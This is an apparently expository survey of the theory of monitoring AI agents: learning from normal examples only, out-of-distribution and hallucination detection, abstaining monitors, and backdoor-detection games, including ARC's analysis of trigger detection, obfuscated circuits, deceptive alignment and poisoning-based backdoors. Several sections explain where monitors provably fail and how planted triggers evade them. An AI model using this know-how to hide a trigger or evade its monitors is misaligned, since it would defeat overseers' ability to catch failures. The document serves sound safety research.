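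Sometimes the tightest fit can be learned but not used, because it is not itself a rule in the class. For example, the tightest fit can be a polygon, which builders cannot deploy if their software runs only linear probes. In ordinary PAC learning, requiring the learner to output a rule from the class does not change which classes are learnable. Ben-David and colleagues proved that in one-sided learning it does, and that the class then needs *uniform exterior separability* as well as a finite VC dimension. This property requires that for every small share η there is a number M, the same for all samples, such that each sample has a suitable list of M rules from the class. Every rule on the list must classify the whole sample as normal, and at most a share η of the rules may classify any given reading outside the tightest fit as normal. The learner then picks a rule from the list at random.

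One of their examples can be restated for the agent. Suppose the builders know that the safe commands are either command 1 alone, command 2 alone, or both of these and one unknown third command. If the record contains many uses of commands 1 and 2 and nothing else, the smallest set that fits the record is "1 and 2", which is not an allowed rule. The learner therefore adds a third command, chosen at random from N candidates. Any particular dangerous command has at most a 1/N chance of passing as safe. This refuted a 1987 conjecture that such classes were unlearnable. For some classes the learner must choose at random, because no deterministic learner works. But the builders make the choice only once, so if it lets a dangerous command pass as safe, the monitor misses that failure every time.

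*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) shows more generally that every class with a finite VC dimension d becomes learnable from normal examples if the builders also have unlabelled cases from a reference source that covers the real one. In the simplest version, no set of cases may be more than 1/σ times as likely in use as in the reference data. A log that is half real tasks and half junk meets this condition with σ = 1/2. The number of examples then grows as d/(εσ)², or about 4 × 10¹⁶ for the agent with d = 100 and ε at 1 in 10 million. Under an extra assumption, it falls to d/ε, or about a billion, as before.

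The most important assumption here is the covering condition, which requires the unlabelled data to already contain the new failures at at least σ times their real frequency. Logs collected before an update to the agent can't meet this condition for failures that first appear after the update.

### Detecting cases unlike the training data

Cases from a source other than the training distribution are *out-of-distribution*. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a PAC-style definition of when detecting them is learnable. The learner trains only on normal cases and is then tested on a mixture of normal and novel ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in its class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every pair of normal and novel distributions under consideration.

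If those pairs include every possible one, detection is not learnable, because normal and novel cases may overlap. For example, the delete-command reading is "none" in 90% of normal tasks and "several" in 1%. Suppose half the cases in use are novel. If all the novel cases read "several", the best rule alarms on "several" and is wrong 0.5% of the time. If they all read "none", the best rule alarms on "none" and is wrong 45% of the time. The training data are identical in both situations, and any rule the builders fix in advance is more than five percentage points worse than the best rule in at least one of them. Fang and colleagues proved that the impossibility remains when detectors are scored by AUROC instead of by error.

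Detection can be unlearnable even when normal and novel cases do not overlap. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable if some rule in a class of finite VC dimension separates the two perfectly. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a class of VC dimension 1. In their example the readings are numbers between 0 and 1, and each rule treats every number except one as normal. If the failures all sit at the excluded number, no amount of normal data reveals which number it is, because any finite record leaves out nearly all the numbers. The trigger phrase poses nearly the same problem. Almost all of the 10³² possible phrases are missing from the log, so their absence does not reveal which one is dangerous.

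They also show that if a share α of the cases in use are novel, no method can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α) for every non-overlapping pair. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an error of α. So if one case in a million is novel, the best guaranteed error is lower than that monitor's by at most one part in a million.

Further assumptions restore learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish detectors that eventually succeed from those whose builders can set the number of examples in advance.

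| Assumption, besides no overlap | Succeeds eventually | Number of examples fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known size between normal and novel readings | Yes | Only if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
| Smooth density for normal or for novel cases, with known constants | Yes | Only if the width of the normal region has a known limit |
| Convex normal region, two or more dimensions | No | No |
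| Convex normal region, and normal readings have a density | Yes | No |

A gap between failures and normal readings is the easiest assumption to use. If no failure lies within a distance τ of any normal reading, the monitor can treat everything within τ of a normal example as normal and flag the rest, and it will never miss a failure. Its false alarms disappear once every normal reading is within τ of an example. The number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A region 10τ wide needs on the order of 10 examples in one dimension and 10 billion in ten. Probes often read thousands of activations, each of which adds a dimension.

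Convexity means that any reading between two normal readings is also normal, so the monitor can treat the region spanned by its examples as safe. On a line, this is the interval monitor again. In a plane, the monitor can fail badly, for the same reason that half-planes do. If nearly all normal readings lie on the edge of a disc, the region spanned by any finite sample contains almost no new normal readings.

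Fang and colleagues found that, for monitors that are fully connected neural networks, detection across all non-overlapping pairs is learnable if and only if the number of possible readings is finite. A 10,000-word vocabulary allows a finite number of 1,000-word transcripts, 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, but a learner that relied on finiteness alone would have to be trained on most of them.

Out-of-distribution detectors nevertheless do reasonably well on image benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the benchmarks may have favourable properties, such as a geometric gap between the two kinds of image. That is plausible, though they did not test it. For a monitor there is a further problem, which is that novelty and failure are different things. Most unusual tasks are harmless, and an agent can lose data in a new way while producing an ordinary-looking transcript. (How much real monitors lose when inputs change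 is a matter for measurement.)

### Deciding whether a model ever errs

False statements by language models are called *hallucinations*. Examples of correct statements are plentiful, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether a detector can learn from them alone to tell if a model hallucinates.

The setup assumes a numbered, possibly infinite, list of candidate sets of correct statements, one of which is the true set. The detector receives a stream in which every correct statement eventually appears. At each step, it can check finitely many statements to see which candidate sets contain them and whether the model can produce them. It then guesses whether the model can produce any statement outside the true set. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on.

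They proved that a successful detector exists exactly when a learner could work out the true set from the same stream. A learner that knows the true set can detect false statements by comparing the model's outputs with it. Conversely, a learner with a detector can run it on each candidate set as if that set were the model's output. The learner rejects candidates in which the detector finds false statements, along with candidates that lack a statement from the stream, and picks the first one left. Working out the true set is a classical problem called *language identification in the limit*, which E. Mark Gold posed in 1967. In 1980 Dana Angluin characterised the lists of candidate sets for which it can be solved, and few lists qualify.

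In a standard example, all statements are numbered, and either all of them are correct or only the first n are, for some unknown n. The model can produce every statement, so it hallucinates unless all of them are correct. An adversary shows the detector statement 1 repeatedly until it concludes that the model hallucinates, as it eventually must to be right in the case where only statement 1 is correct. The adversary then shows statement 2 until the detector concludes the same again, and so on. The resulting stream contains every statement, so it fits the case where all of them are correct, and in that case the detector has been wrong infinitely often.

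Yet this list is easy to learn in the PAC sense. The candidates are ranges that start at 1, and the tightest fit learns them from one side. PAC learning tolerates a small share of errors, whereas here a model counts as hallucinating if it could produce even one false statement. The reverse happens when the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Their VC dimension is infinite, but the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far eventually identifies the true set. (Karbasi and colleagues say detection is impossible for this list, which appears to be a slip and does not affect the theorem.) An impossibility in one framework therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

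Labelled errors make detection possible for every countable list, provided the stream eventually contains every statement, each marked correct or incorrect. The monitor answers "no hallucinations" until it finds a statement marked incorrect that the model can produce.

Karbasi and colleagues read this result as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It supports collecting labelled errors, but it holds in the limit and doesn't give the number of examples needed. The detector is certain to be right eventually, but it may be wrong for any length of time first. For the agent with a trigger phrase, the detector would output "no failures" until the phrase appeared in the stream. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs, what happens when some labels are wrong, and whether the task is easier if the detector only has to decide whether hallucinations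 exceed some frequency.

### Monitors that may abstain

A monitor can pass unfamiliar tasks to a reviewer instead of having to guess whether each is "normal" or a "failure". Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that this gives a guarantee even if the cases in use have no relation to the training data, provided the learner receives an unlabelled batch of those cases before it chooses where to abstain. They call this setting *PQ learning*, after the training distribution P and the distribution in use, Q.

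Suppose, for example, that a task fails exactly when the number of bytes it writes falls in one unknown range, and that the training data contain only normal tasks. The failing range must then lie within a single gap between neighbouring training examples. If more than k new tasks fall in the same gap, the monitor abstains on them. It treats all other tasks as normal. If it doesn't abstain on the tasks in the gap containing the failing range, there are at most k of them, so it misses at most k failures.

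How often the monitor abstains depends on how much training data there is. Suppose the builders allow one miss among the next 10 million tasks. With 10 million training tasks, about three quarters of the new tasks share a gap with another new task by chance, and the monitor abstains on all of them. With 10 billion training tasks, it abstains on about 0.2% of the new tasks.

For other classes, the researchers' algorithm, *Rejectron*, first trains a rule h in the usual way. It then searches the class for a second rule that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases, and the monitor abstains wherever the two disagree. The search repeats on the remaining cases until no such rule disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the batch. The remaining cases that h gets wrong then make up at most a share ε of the batch. If there were more, the true rule,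 which is one of the candidates, would disagree with h there and the search would continue. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

With n training examples and n unlabelled cases, the guarantee is that h answers wrongly on at most 2ε\* of future cases from Q and abstains on at most ε\* of cases from P, where

ε\* = √(8d·ln(2n)/n) + 8·ln(16/δ)/n.

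For d = 100, 10 million tasks of each kind and 95% confidence, ε\* is 3.7%. So however much the tasks change, at most about 7% of them get a wrong answer. This bound protects against a new failure that suddenly becomes common, such as an attack that many users copy, but not against a failure that occurs in one task in a million.

Builders can also reduce errors by abstaining more often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, keeping the error to ε requires abstaining on a share d/(nε) of ordinary tasks. With ε at 1 in 10 million and 10¹² tasks of each kind, that share is 0.1%, or 10,000 reviews per 10 million tasks. No method can in general make errors and abstentions together fall faster than √(d/n), whereas the error of ordinary PAC learning falls as d/n. A follow-up, *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021), stresses that the unlabelled cases are provably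 necessary.

There can be no absolute limit on how often the monitor abstains in use, because it may have to abstain on every task if every task is new. However, its abstention rate under Q exceeds its rate under P by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Two assumptions matter a great deal for a monitor. The first is that the rule that determines which inputs fail stays the same, even if the inputs change arbitrarily. An update to the agent can break this assumption. The second is that the rule lies in the class. If the best rule in the class has an error of η under both distributions, no method can guarantee that its rates of error and abstention are both below √(η/8). When η is 1 in 10 million, this bound is about 1 in 9,000, which is more than a hundred times the agent's failure rate.

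In a test on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters. Half of each test set was ordinary, and the other half was either capitals or thousands of near-copies of a few letters that the classifier was known to misread. A simple version of their method trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and abstains on images that clearly belong to the test set. At a suitable threshold, it made few errors and seldom abstained on ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that decides where to abstain without looking at the test set, had an error rate of 0.8% with capitals but 77% with the near-copies. Because half the test cases were novel, the experiment provides little evidence about rare failures.

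### Tests that certify a rule for new data

Rejectron relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled sample, a problem that is NP-hard even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) avoids that step by accepting or rejecting a whole batch of new cases at once. If the test accepts, the learned rule has an error of at most ε on the new distribution. The test must accept with high probability when the new distribution equals the old one, but it may reject a harmless change.

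Their main method compares *moments*, which are averages of products of readings. It computes all moments of up to k readings in the new batch and rejects the batch if any differ noticeably from their values in training. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training data and uses its sign as the rule. This works for classes whose rules lie between two polynomials of degree k that are close together on average. The squared difference between the two polynomials is also a polynomial, so matching moments up to a suitable degree keeps the average difference small on the new data too. With 1,000 readings and k = 4, there are about 42 billion moments to check.

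The efficient algorithms also need a well-behaved training distribution, such as a Gaussian. For half-spaces, the many-dimensional version of half-planes, the fastest result applies when the boundary passes through the centre of the data. That leaves a large share of cases on each side, so the boundary can't describe a rare failure. For general half-spaces, the running time is the number of readings raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, that is about 10⁴⁸ steps for 1,000 readings and an ε of 1 in 10 million.

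When failures are too rare to appear in the training data, their algorithm returns a rule that never raises an alarm, together with a certificate that failures remain rare in the new batch. This may be useful, but it doesn't detect any failures.

For some classes, certification is far harder than learning. Klivans and colleagues proved that certifying convex regions takes time exponential in the number of readings, whereas learning them without shift takes time exponential in only about the square root of that number. With 100 readings, ignoring constants and logarithms, certification takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and learning takes 2¹⁰. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends certification to some neural networks under milder assumptions about the training data.

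Dropping those assumptions altogether would make efficient methods much harder to find. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that if the training distribution can be anything, an efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be turned into an efficient method for abstaining on single cases. The converse was already known. An efficient method of either kind for half-spaces would also give a way to learn formulas of the form "(A and B) or (C and D) or ...", a problem researchers have been unable to solve for decades.

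The same paper shows, however, that half-spaces are efficiently learnable with abstention, without assumptions on either distribution, if the learner can ask for the correct labels of cases it constructs itself before it sees the new batch. The queries locate the boundary precisely enough for the monitor to answer safely for every case well away from it. The algorithm then rescales the remaining cases so that a fair share of them also lie well away from the boundary, and repeats the process. Builders who can run the agent on tasks they design have a similar ability. They may not have it for a probe, because it is hard to write a task that produces a chosen set of activations.

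### Estimating how many failures will be new

None of these methods shows how much novelty to expect. A record of past failures gives an estimate, provided that somebody has sorted them into kinds. The *Good-Turing formula*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

share of future failures of a new kind ≈ kinds recorded exactly once / recorded failures.

If 40 of 200 recorded failures are each the only one of their kind, the estimated probability that the next failure will be of a new kind is 40/200, or 20%. This is the chance that a failure picked at random from the record is of a kind that does not occur among the other 199. If failures are independent and come from a fixed source, the average of this estimate exactly equals the average probability that the 200th failure is of a kind absent from the first 199.

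The formula agrees with the earlier example of 100 equally common bugs. After 230 failures, about 10% of the bugs have not yet appeared. The expected number of bugs seen exactly once is 23, and 23/230 is also 10%.

The estimate limits the recall of a monitor that catches only known kinds of failure. If 20% of failures are of new kinds, a monitor that catches 95% of the others and none of the new ones would have a recall of about 76%. The estimate is considerably uncertain with a record this small. If 15 kinds occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about four percentage points. The agent's own 10 failures are far too few for a useful estimate. If all 10 were of the same kind, the estimate would be zero, yet a record of 10 failures would miss a second kind that causes a quarter of all failures about 6% of the time.

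The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. Sorting failures by the exact file lost makes nearly every one unique and pushes the estimate towards 100%, while grouping them all under "data loss" brings it to zero. The useful definition puts two failures in the same kind if training the monitor on one would let it catch the other.

Repeated failures from one cause can make the estimate too low. If one user's faulty script caused 100 of the 200 failures, those 100 are one incident rather than 100 independent draws. That leaves 101 incidents, and with the same 40 single cases the estimate rises to about 40%.

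The formula also assumes that future failures come from the same source as the recorded ones. An update to the agent, a change of users, or someone starting to use a trigger phrase can introduce new kinds of failure at any frequency. Even without such changes, the record contains only failures that somebody noticed. If the builders compile it from the monitor's alarms, it will never include a kind of failure that the monitor always misses, and the estimate can approach zero while those failures continue.

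## Can a monitor catch a hidden trigger in a model it can inspect?

A record of past tasks will usually contain no example of a rare trigger taking effect. But a monitor with white-box access can also run the watched model on any number of inputs and follow the computation behind each answer. The question is whether this is enough to detect a *backdoor*, a modification that plants a trigger in a model.

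Builders could look for a trigger before deployment by examining the model alone, but this is very hard in the worst case. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studied networks of ReLU units, a standard building block, with triggers whose values come from a finite set. Deciding whether such a network has a trigger belongs with questions of the form "is there a trigger such that, for all inputs, ...", which most computer scientists believe are harder than NP-complete problems. Particular networks may still be easy to check. Other researchers have shown that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish some backdoored models from ordinary ones.

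Checking one input at a time may be easier, because the monitor only has to determine whether that input is a trigger.

### The detection game

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) framed this task as a game between an attacker and a defender, here the monitor. The watched model is a function from a known class that outputs 0 or 1 on every input, for example "keep the files" or "delete them". The game has four steps.

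1. The attacker, who knows the monitor's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from the class.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses an altered function from the same class. It must differ from the original on the trigger, and it may differ on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the monitor receives the original function with a fresh random input or the altered function with the trigger. The monitor must say which.

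The monitor is given the function's full description and can draw random inputs from the distribution. A monitor that guesses wins half the time. Here ε limits how much the attacker may change, whereas in earlier sections it was the error a learner may make.

Detection is possible because the trigger is drawn at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that disagree on a single rare input and present either one as the original. A monitor could not determine from the functions which one was the original.

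The order of the steps matters for the same reason. Suppose there are a billion equally likely inputs, each function in the class answers 1 on exactly one of them, and ε is two in a billion. Under the rules, the attacker first commits to an original function, such as the one that answers 1 on input A. Input B is then drawn as the trigger. The altered function has to answer 1 on B, so a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the answer is 1 wins almost every time.

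If the attacker sees B before choosing the original, they can force the monitor to guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of just 1. They can choose an original function that outputs 1 only on B and an altered version that outputs 1 only on a random input C. In both cases, the monitor receives a function that outputs 1 on a single random input, along with an unrelated input on which the function almost certainly outputs 0.

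Real attackers choose their own triggers, so drawing the trigger at random is a serious restriction. The game favours the attacker in other respects. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that defence is harder when the attacker chooses the distribution than when it is fixed.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

Here d is the VC dimension of the class that the watched model comes from, not of the monitor's own rules as in earlier sections. Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computing time, the monitor's chance of winning can approach 1 exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. One method wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε against every attacker. For every method, some attacker can limit the monitor's probability of winning to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2 or 1/2, whichever is higher.

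The successful method predicts how the original function would have answered on the suspect input, and it raises an alarm if the actual answer is different. The monitor doesn't have the original function, so it relearns an approximation from the function it received:

1. It draws m − 1 random inputs and records the function's answers on them.
2. It predicts the answer on the suspect input from these examples alone. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth does this with an average error of at most d/m.
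3. It repeats both steps r times with fresh samples, and raises an alarm if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

Each sample has to be fairly small. If the monitor received the altered function, a sample may include inputs whose answers the attacker changed, and the prediction may then reproduce the backdoor. The probability that a sample includes such an input is at most (m − 1)ε. The proof sets m just above 1/(5ε), so this probability is at most one in five.

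If d is 1,000, ε is one in a million, and there are 1,000 votes, then m is 200,001 and each prediction has an average error of at most 0.5%.

Suppose first that the monitor received the original function. A false alarm requires more than half of the votes to be wrong, but on average at most 0.5% are, so the wrong share would have to be more than 100 times its average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative reaches 100 times its average at most 1% of the time, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

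If the monitor received the altered function, it misses the alteration only if at least half of the votes are wrong. Then either at least a quarter of the samples contain a changed answer, or at least a quarter of the predictions would have failed even with clean samples. Markov's inequality limits the probability of that many failed predictions to 2%. On average, at most a fifth of the samples contain a changed answer. Because the samples are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that at least a quarter do to exp(−1,000/200), or about 0.7%. The miss rate is therefore at most 2.7%.

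The coin toss makes the two situations equally likely, so the overall error is at most the average of 1% and 2.7%, or about 1.84%. The general formula is

error ≤ 3d/m + ½·exp(−r/200).

If ε is one in 10,000 instead, m is only 2,001, about twice d. The formula then gives an error of at most 150%, which guarantees nothing. Detection may still work at that ε, because the theorem leaves a gap between what the voting method guarantees and the limit that no method can exceed. The table shows this gap for d = 1,000 and 1,000 votes.

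| Altered share ε | Examples per vote | Guaranteed chance of winning | Upper limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 50%, by guessing | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,000 | 50%, by guessing | 95% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 200,000 | 98% | 99.95% |

The upper limit comes from an attacker who uses 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One input is very common, and the other 999 each have probability ε. The attacker gives the rare inputs random answers, then flips the answer on the trigger. The answers are still random after the flip, so the monitor can only guess whether a rare input is the trigger.

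### Why rarer alterations are easier to detect

In this game, a smaller ε improves the monitor's chances, whereas a monitor that learns from recorded failures needs a longer record when failures are rarer. Here the monitor learns normal behaviour without having to see a failure, and a rarer alteration contaminates fewer of its samples. It can therefore use larger samples, which let it predict the original answers more accurately.

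Christiano and colleagues also explain this from the attacker's side. If ε is small compared with 1/d, the altered function must be a very "strange" member of its class, because it differs from the original on a randomly chosen input and almost nowhere else. Relearning replaces it with a similar but more "normal" function. They compare this to *regularisation*, which pushes a learner towards simpler or more typical rules.

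Winning the game is easier than running a useful monitor, because half of the monitor's cases in the game are triggers. Suppose the trigger appears in real use only as often as any other rare input. Against the attacker with 999 rare inputs, the monitor cannot tell the trigger from the other 998, so on average at most one alarm in 999 is true, however small ε is. The voting method's guarantee is even weaker, because it allows a 1% false-alarm rate, which is far too high for triggers this rare. If somebody submits the trigger on purpose, it appears more often and a larger share of the alarms is true.

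The theorem also guarantees little for large models. According to ARC's post about the paper, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension d of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. The voting guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below 1/(30d). For a model with 10 billion parameters, that is about one in 300 billion, far below the data-loss agent's failure rate of one in a million. ARC adds that neural networks often learn from far fewer examples than VC bounds suggest, and that relearning would benefit too. That is reasonable, but it relies on experience with neural networks rather than on the theorem.

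Christiano and colleagues also analysed a method that doesn't require relearning. The monitor picks one function at random from the class, favouring those that rarely disagree with the function it received. It raises an alarm if the two functions give different answers on the suspect input. Changing a few of the received function's answers hardly alters which functions lie near it, so the attacker has little influence over the choice. With suitable starting weights on the functions, the error is at most proportional to dε·log(1/(dε)), a logarithmic factor worse than voting. The researchers consider this method more promising for real models because it needs one draw instead of many relearned copies. Builders might approximate it by adding random noise to the trained parameters.

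### When computing time is limited

The prediction method in the voting proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also asked what an efficient monitor can do. They call a class *efficiently defendable* if some polynomial-time monitor achieves any desired confidence, provided ε is below a limit that shrinks only polynomially.

Every efficiently PAC learnable class is also efficiently defendable. The monitor uses the efficient learner to make its predictions, and the limit on ε allows samples as large as the learner needs.

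The reverse does not hold. The proof uses a class of functions whose answers come from a *random oracle*, an idealised table of random bits that every program can consult. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted alteration, and a monitor that never raises an alarm wins. But no efficient learner can learn the class, because that would require predicting random bits. The researchers then extended the class so that each function may have one special input, listed openly in its description. This gives the attacker permitted alterations, which the monitor detects by checking whether the suspect input is the listed one. The researchers describe this example as somewhat contrived, but they conjecture that a similar class exists that needs no oracle and whose functions run efficiently.

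Replacing the whole model with a clean one is harder than judging one input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) considers a defender who can query a suspect model and wants to produce a clean function with good accuracy. In general, the defender cannot do this faster than by learning the function from random examples. Even if the suspect model has no hidden trigger, querying it does not necessarily make the function easier to learn.

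For general programs, efficient detection is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues proved this for *Boolean circuits* of polynomial size, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. No monitor that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a chance of winning noticeably above one half, even though it sees the complete circuit. This holds even when the attacker changes the answer on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the number of input bits. The difficulty in that case is entirely computational, because ε is tiny compared with 1/d and a monitor with unlimited time would therefore win almost every game.

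The proof assumes that *one-way functions* and efficient *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that, if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a rewritten version came from. Jain, Lin and Sahai showed in 2021 how to build it from well-studied hardness assumptions.

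The result rules out any single efficient monitor that works for every circuit, even one that runs for far longer than the circuit itself. ARC notes that circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient method can work for every network either. But the theorem concerns functions that an attacker has built to resist analysis, and it doesn't show that an ordinary trained network is one of them. The monitor also isn't told how the attacker built the function. Christiano and colleagues point out that detection would be easy with the secret key used in their construction.

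### Following the computation instead of relearning

Some monitors can use the way a function computes its answer. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, and their main example uses decision trees. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches on the result until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all input bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, a leaf at depth k receives one input in 2ᵏ. The monitor raises an alarm if the suspect input reaches a very deep leaf.

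For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target error of 1%, the monitor raises an alarm if the input reaches a leaf that receives at most one in 100,000 random inputs, which means a leaf at depth 17 or more. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that rare, together they would receive at most 1% of random inputs, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1%.

The monitor seldom misses a trigger because a trigger that is shallow in the original tree must be deep in the altered one. Suppose the trigger reaches depth k in the original tree and depth k\* in the altered one. Any input that reaches the same two leaves also gets different answers from the two trees. Reaching both leaves requires at most k + k\* specific bit values, so at least one input in 2^(k + k\*) reaches them. If ε is below one in 10 billion, k + k\* must be at least 34. The attacker chose the original tree before the random draw, so with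 99% probability the trigger's depth in that tree is at most 16. Its depth in the altered tree must then be at least 18, which is enough to raise an alarm.

This monitor needs no examples and runs the tree only once. Nobody knows whether an efficient learner can learn polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. Some efficient learners can learn them by choosing their own inputs. The monitor could use one of these learners by running the tree on the chosen inputs, but this would take far more than one run.

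The argument assumes that the bits are independent. If real tasks tend to satisfy many of the tree's conditions together, many ordinary tasks can reach a deep leaf, so reaching one no longer shows that an input is unusual.

A similar check does not work for *Boolean formulas*, which combine bits through AND and OR gates. The monitor might look at the pair of values entering each gate and raise an alarm if that pair is rare for random inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which Christiano and colleagues describe. With four bits, the original formula is "x₄ and x₃". The altered formula is

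(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₄ and x₃).

The two disagree only when the first three bits are 1 and the last is 0. In the version with 40 bits, the first bracket requires 39 bits to be 1, which happens for about one random input in 550 billion. A gate that combines them all would therefore reveal the trigger. But the same function can have another form, which for four bits is

((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃.

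This version computes its answer in stages, and at every stage the last bit provides another way to get a 1. Ordinary inputs whose last bit is 1 therefore often produce the same values at a gate as the trigger does. However long the formula is, each possible pair of values reaches each gate on at least one in eight random inputs. Only the combination of values across all the gates is rare, and checking one gate at a time does not detect it.

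The researchers suggest that a monitor might first rewrite the formula in a more revealing form, but they don't have a general method for doing this. Whether polynomial-size formulas are efficiently defendable is an open question. Under a standard hardness assumption they are not efficiently learnable, so if they are defendable, they form a natural class that can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

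### When nobody planted the failure

Christiano and colleagues study planted backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, a failure that could arise in ordinary training. A deceptively aligned model behaves cooperatively when there are signs that it is in training and uncooperatively when those signs are missing. In the analogy, the original function is the cooperative model, the backdoored function is the deceptive model, and the trigger is an input without the signs of training.

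A failure that survives training should be rare enough for the statistical theorem to apply, so this part of the analogy works fairly well. ARC argues that if ε were large compared with 1/d, the bad behaviour would appear often during training, and training would remove it. This argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

The assumption that the trigger is random is much harder to justify. In deceptive alignment, the inputs that trigger the failure depend on the model's own reasoning about its situation. The game draws its trigger from the training distribution, but these inputs may look unlike anything in that distribution. The relearned copies predict well on average over ordinary inputs, with no guarantee for new kinds of input.

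The researchers emphasise a further weakness of relearning. If ordinary training produced the failure, training new copies may produce it again. Suppose the data-loss agent misreads a rare file format because the normal tasks in its training data favour a shortcut. Copies trained on the agent's answers to normal tasks may well learn the same shortcut. Their outputs would then match the agent's when it deletes the wrong file, so the monitor would not flag the deletion. ARC extends this concern to other kinds of regularisation, because the deceptive model might be the more "normal" one by the regulariser's standard.

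The hardness theorem also applies only loosely to trained networks. ARC thinks it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as the cryptographic construction, but notes that people still understand little about how trained networks compute their answers. However, developers can observe the whole training process, including the data, which may help a monitor as the secret key would in the theorem, though nobody has proved this.

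*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies triggers that enter a model only through the labels of its training data. It proves that a training procedure that successfully installs such a trigger has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient learner, training cannot install the trigger. This doesn't contradict the circuit theorem, in which the attacker chooses the altered function directly.

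Kaneko tested the claim on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret. When the rule was learnable, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the rule was based on a problem cryptographers believe to be hard, both stayed at chance. A defender who has caught a trigger in use therefore has good reason to expect that they can learn the general rule. The result does not help find the first example, because it assumes the defender already has representative triggers with correct labels.

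ARC proposes several changes to make the game more realistic. The original function could come from training on a dataset, or the attacker could choose the trigger subject to a condition that takes a lot of computation to check. The rules could also limit the attacker's computing time, or let the monitor see a record of the attacker's computation, which would correspond to watching a model train.

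### Attributing an answer to trusted examples

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* means detecting when a model produces an answer through an unusual internal process, even if the answer looks normal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests a method that starts from a *trusted set* of examples on which the model is known to work normally. The monitor checks how well these examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input.

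To do this, the monitor makes small random changes to the model's weights, typically 1,000 to 2,000 times. After each change, it measures how much probability the model gives to its original answer on the new input and on every trusted example. If the same internal process handles two inputs, the changes should weaken or strengthen both answers together. The monitor averages the correlation between the new input and the trusted examples, and raises an alarm if the average is low. Like the method of choosing a random nearby function, this method examines neighbours of the received model, but it compares how the answers vary instead of the answers themselves.

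For language models, the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to reply with a fixed hostile phrase when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, and another was a short biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third model, training also penalised activations that would let a standard detector separate triggered inputs from normal ones. The Gemma tests used 313 normal inputs, 313 triggered ones and 313 trusted examples, plus 4,096 normal examples to guide the weight changes. The comparison methods were four detectors that read activations. The table gives the AUROC after the longest training run for each trigger, counting only inputs on which the model behaved as intended.

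| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, activations disguised | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

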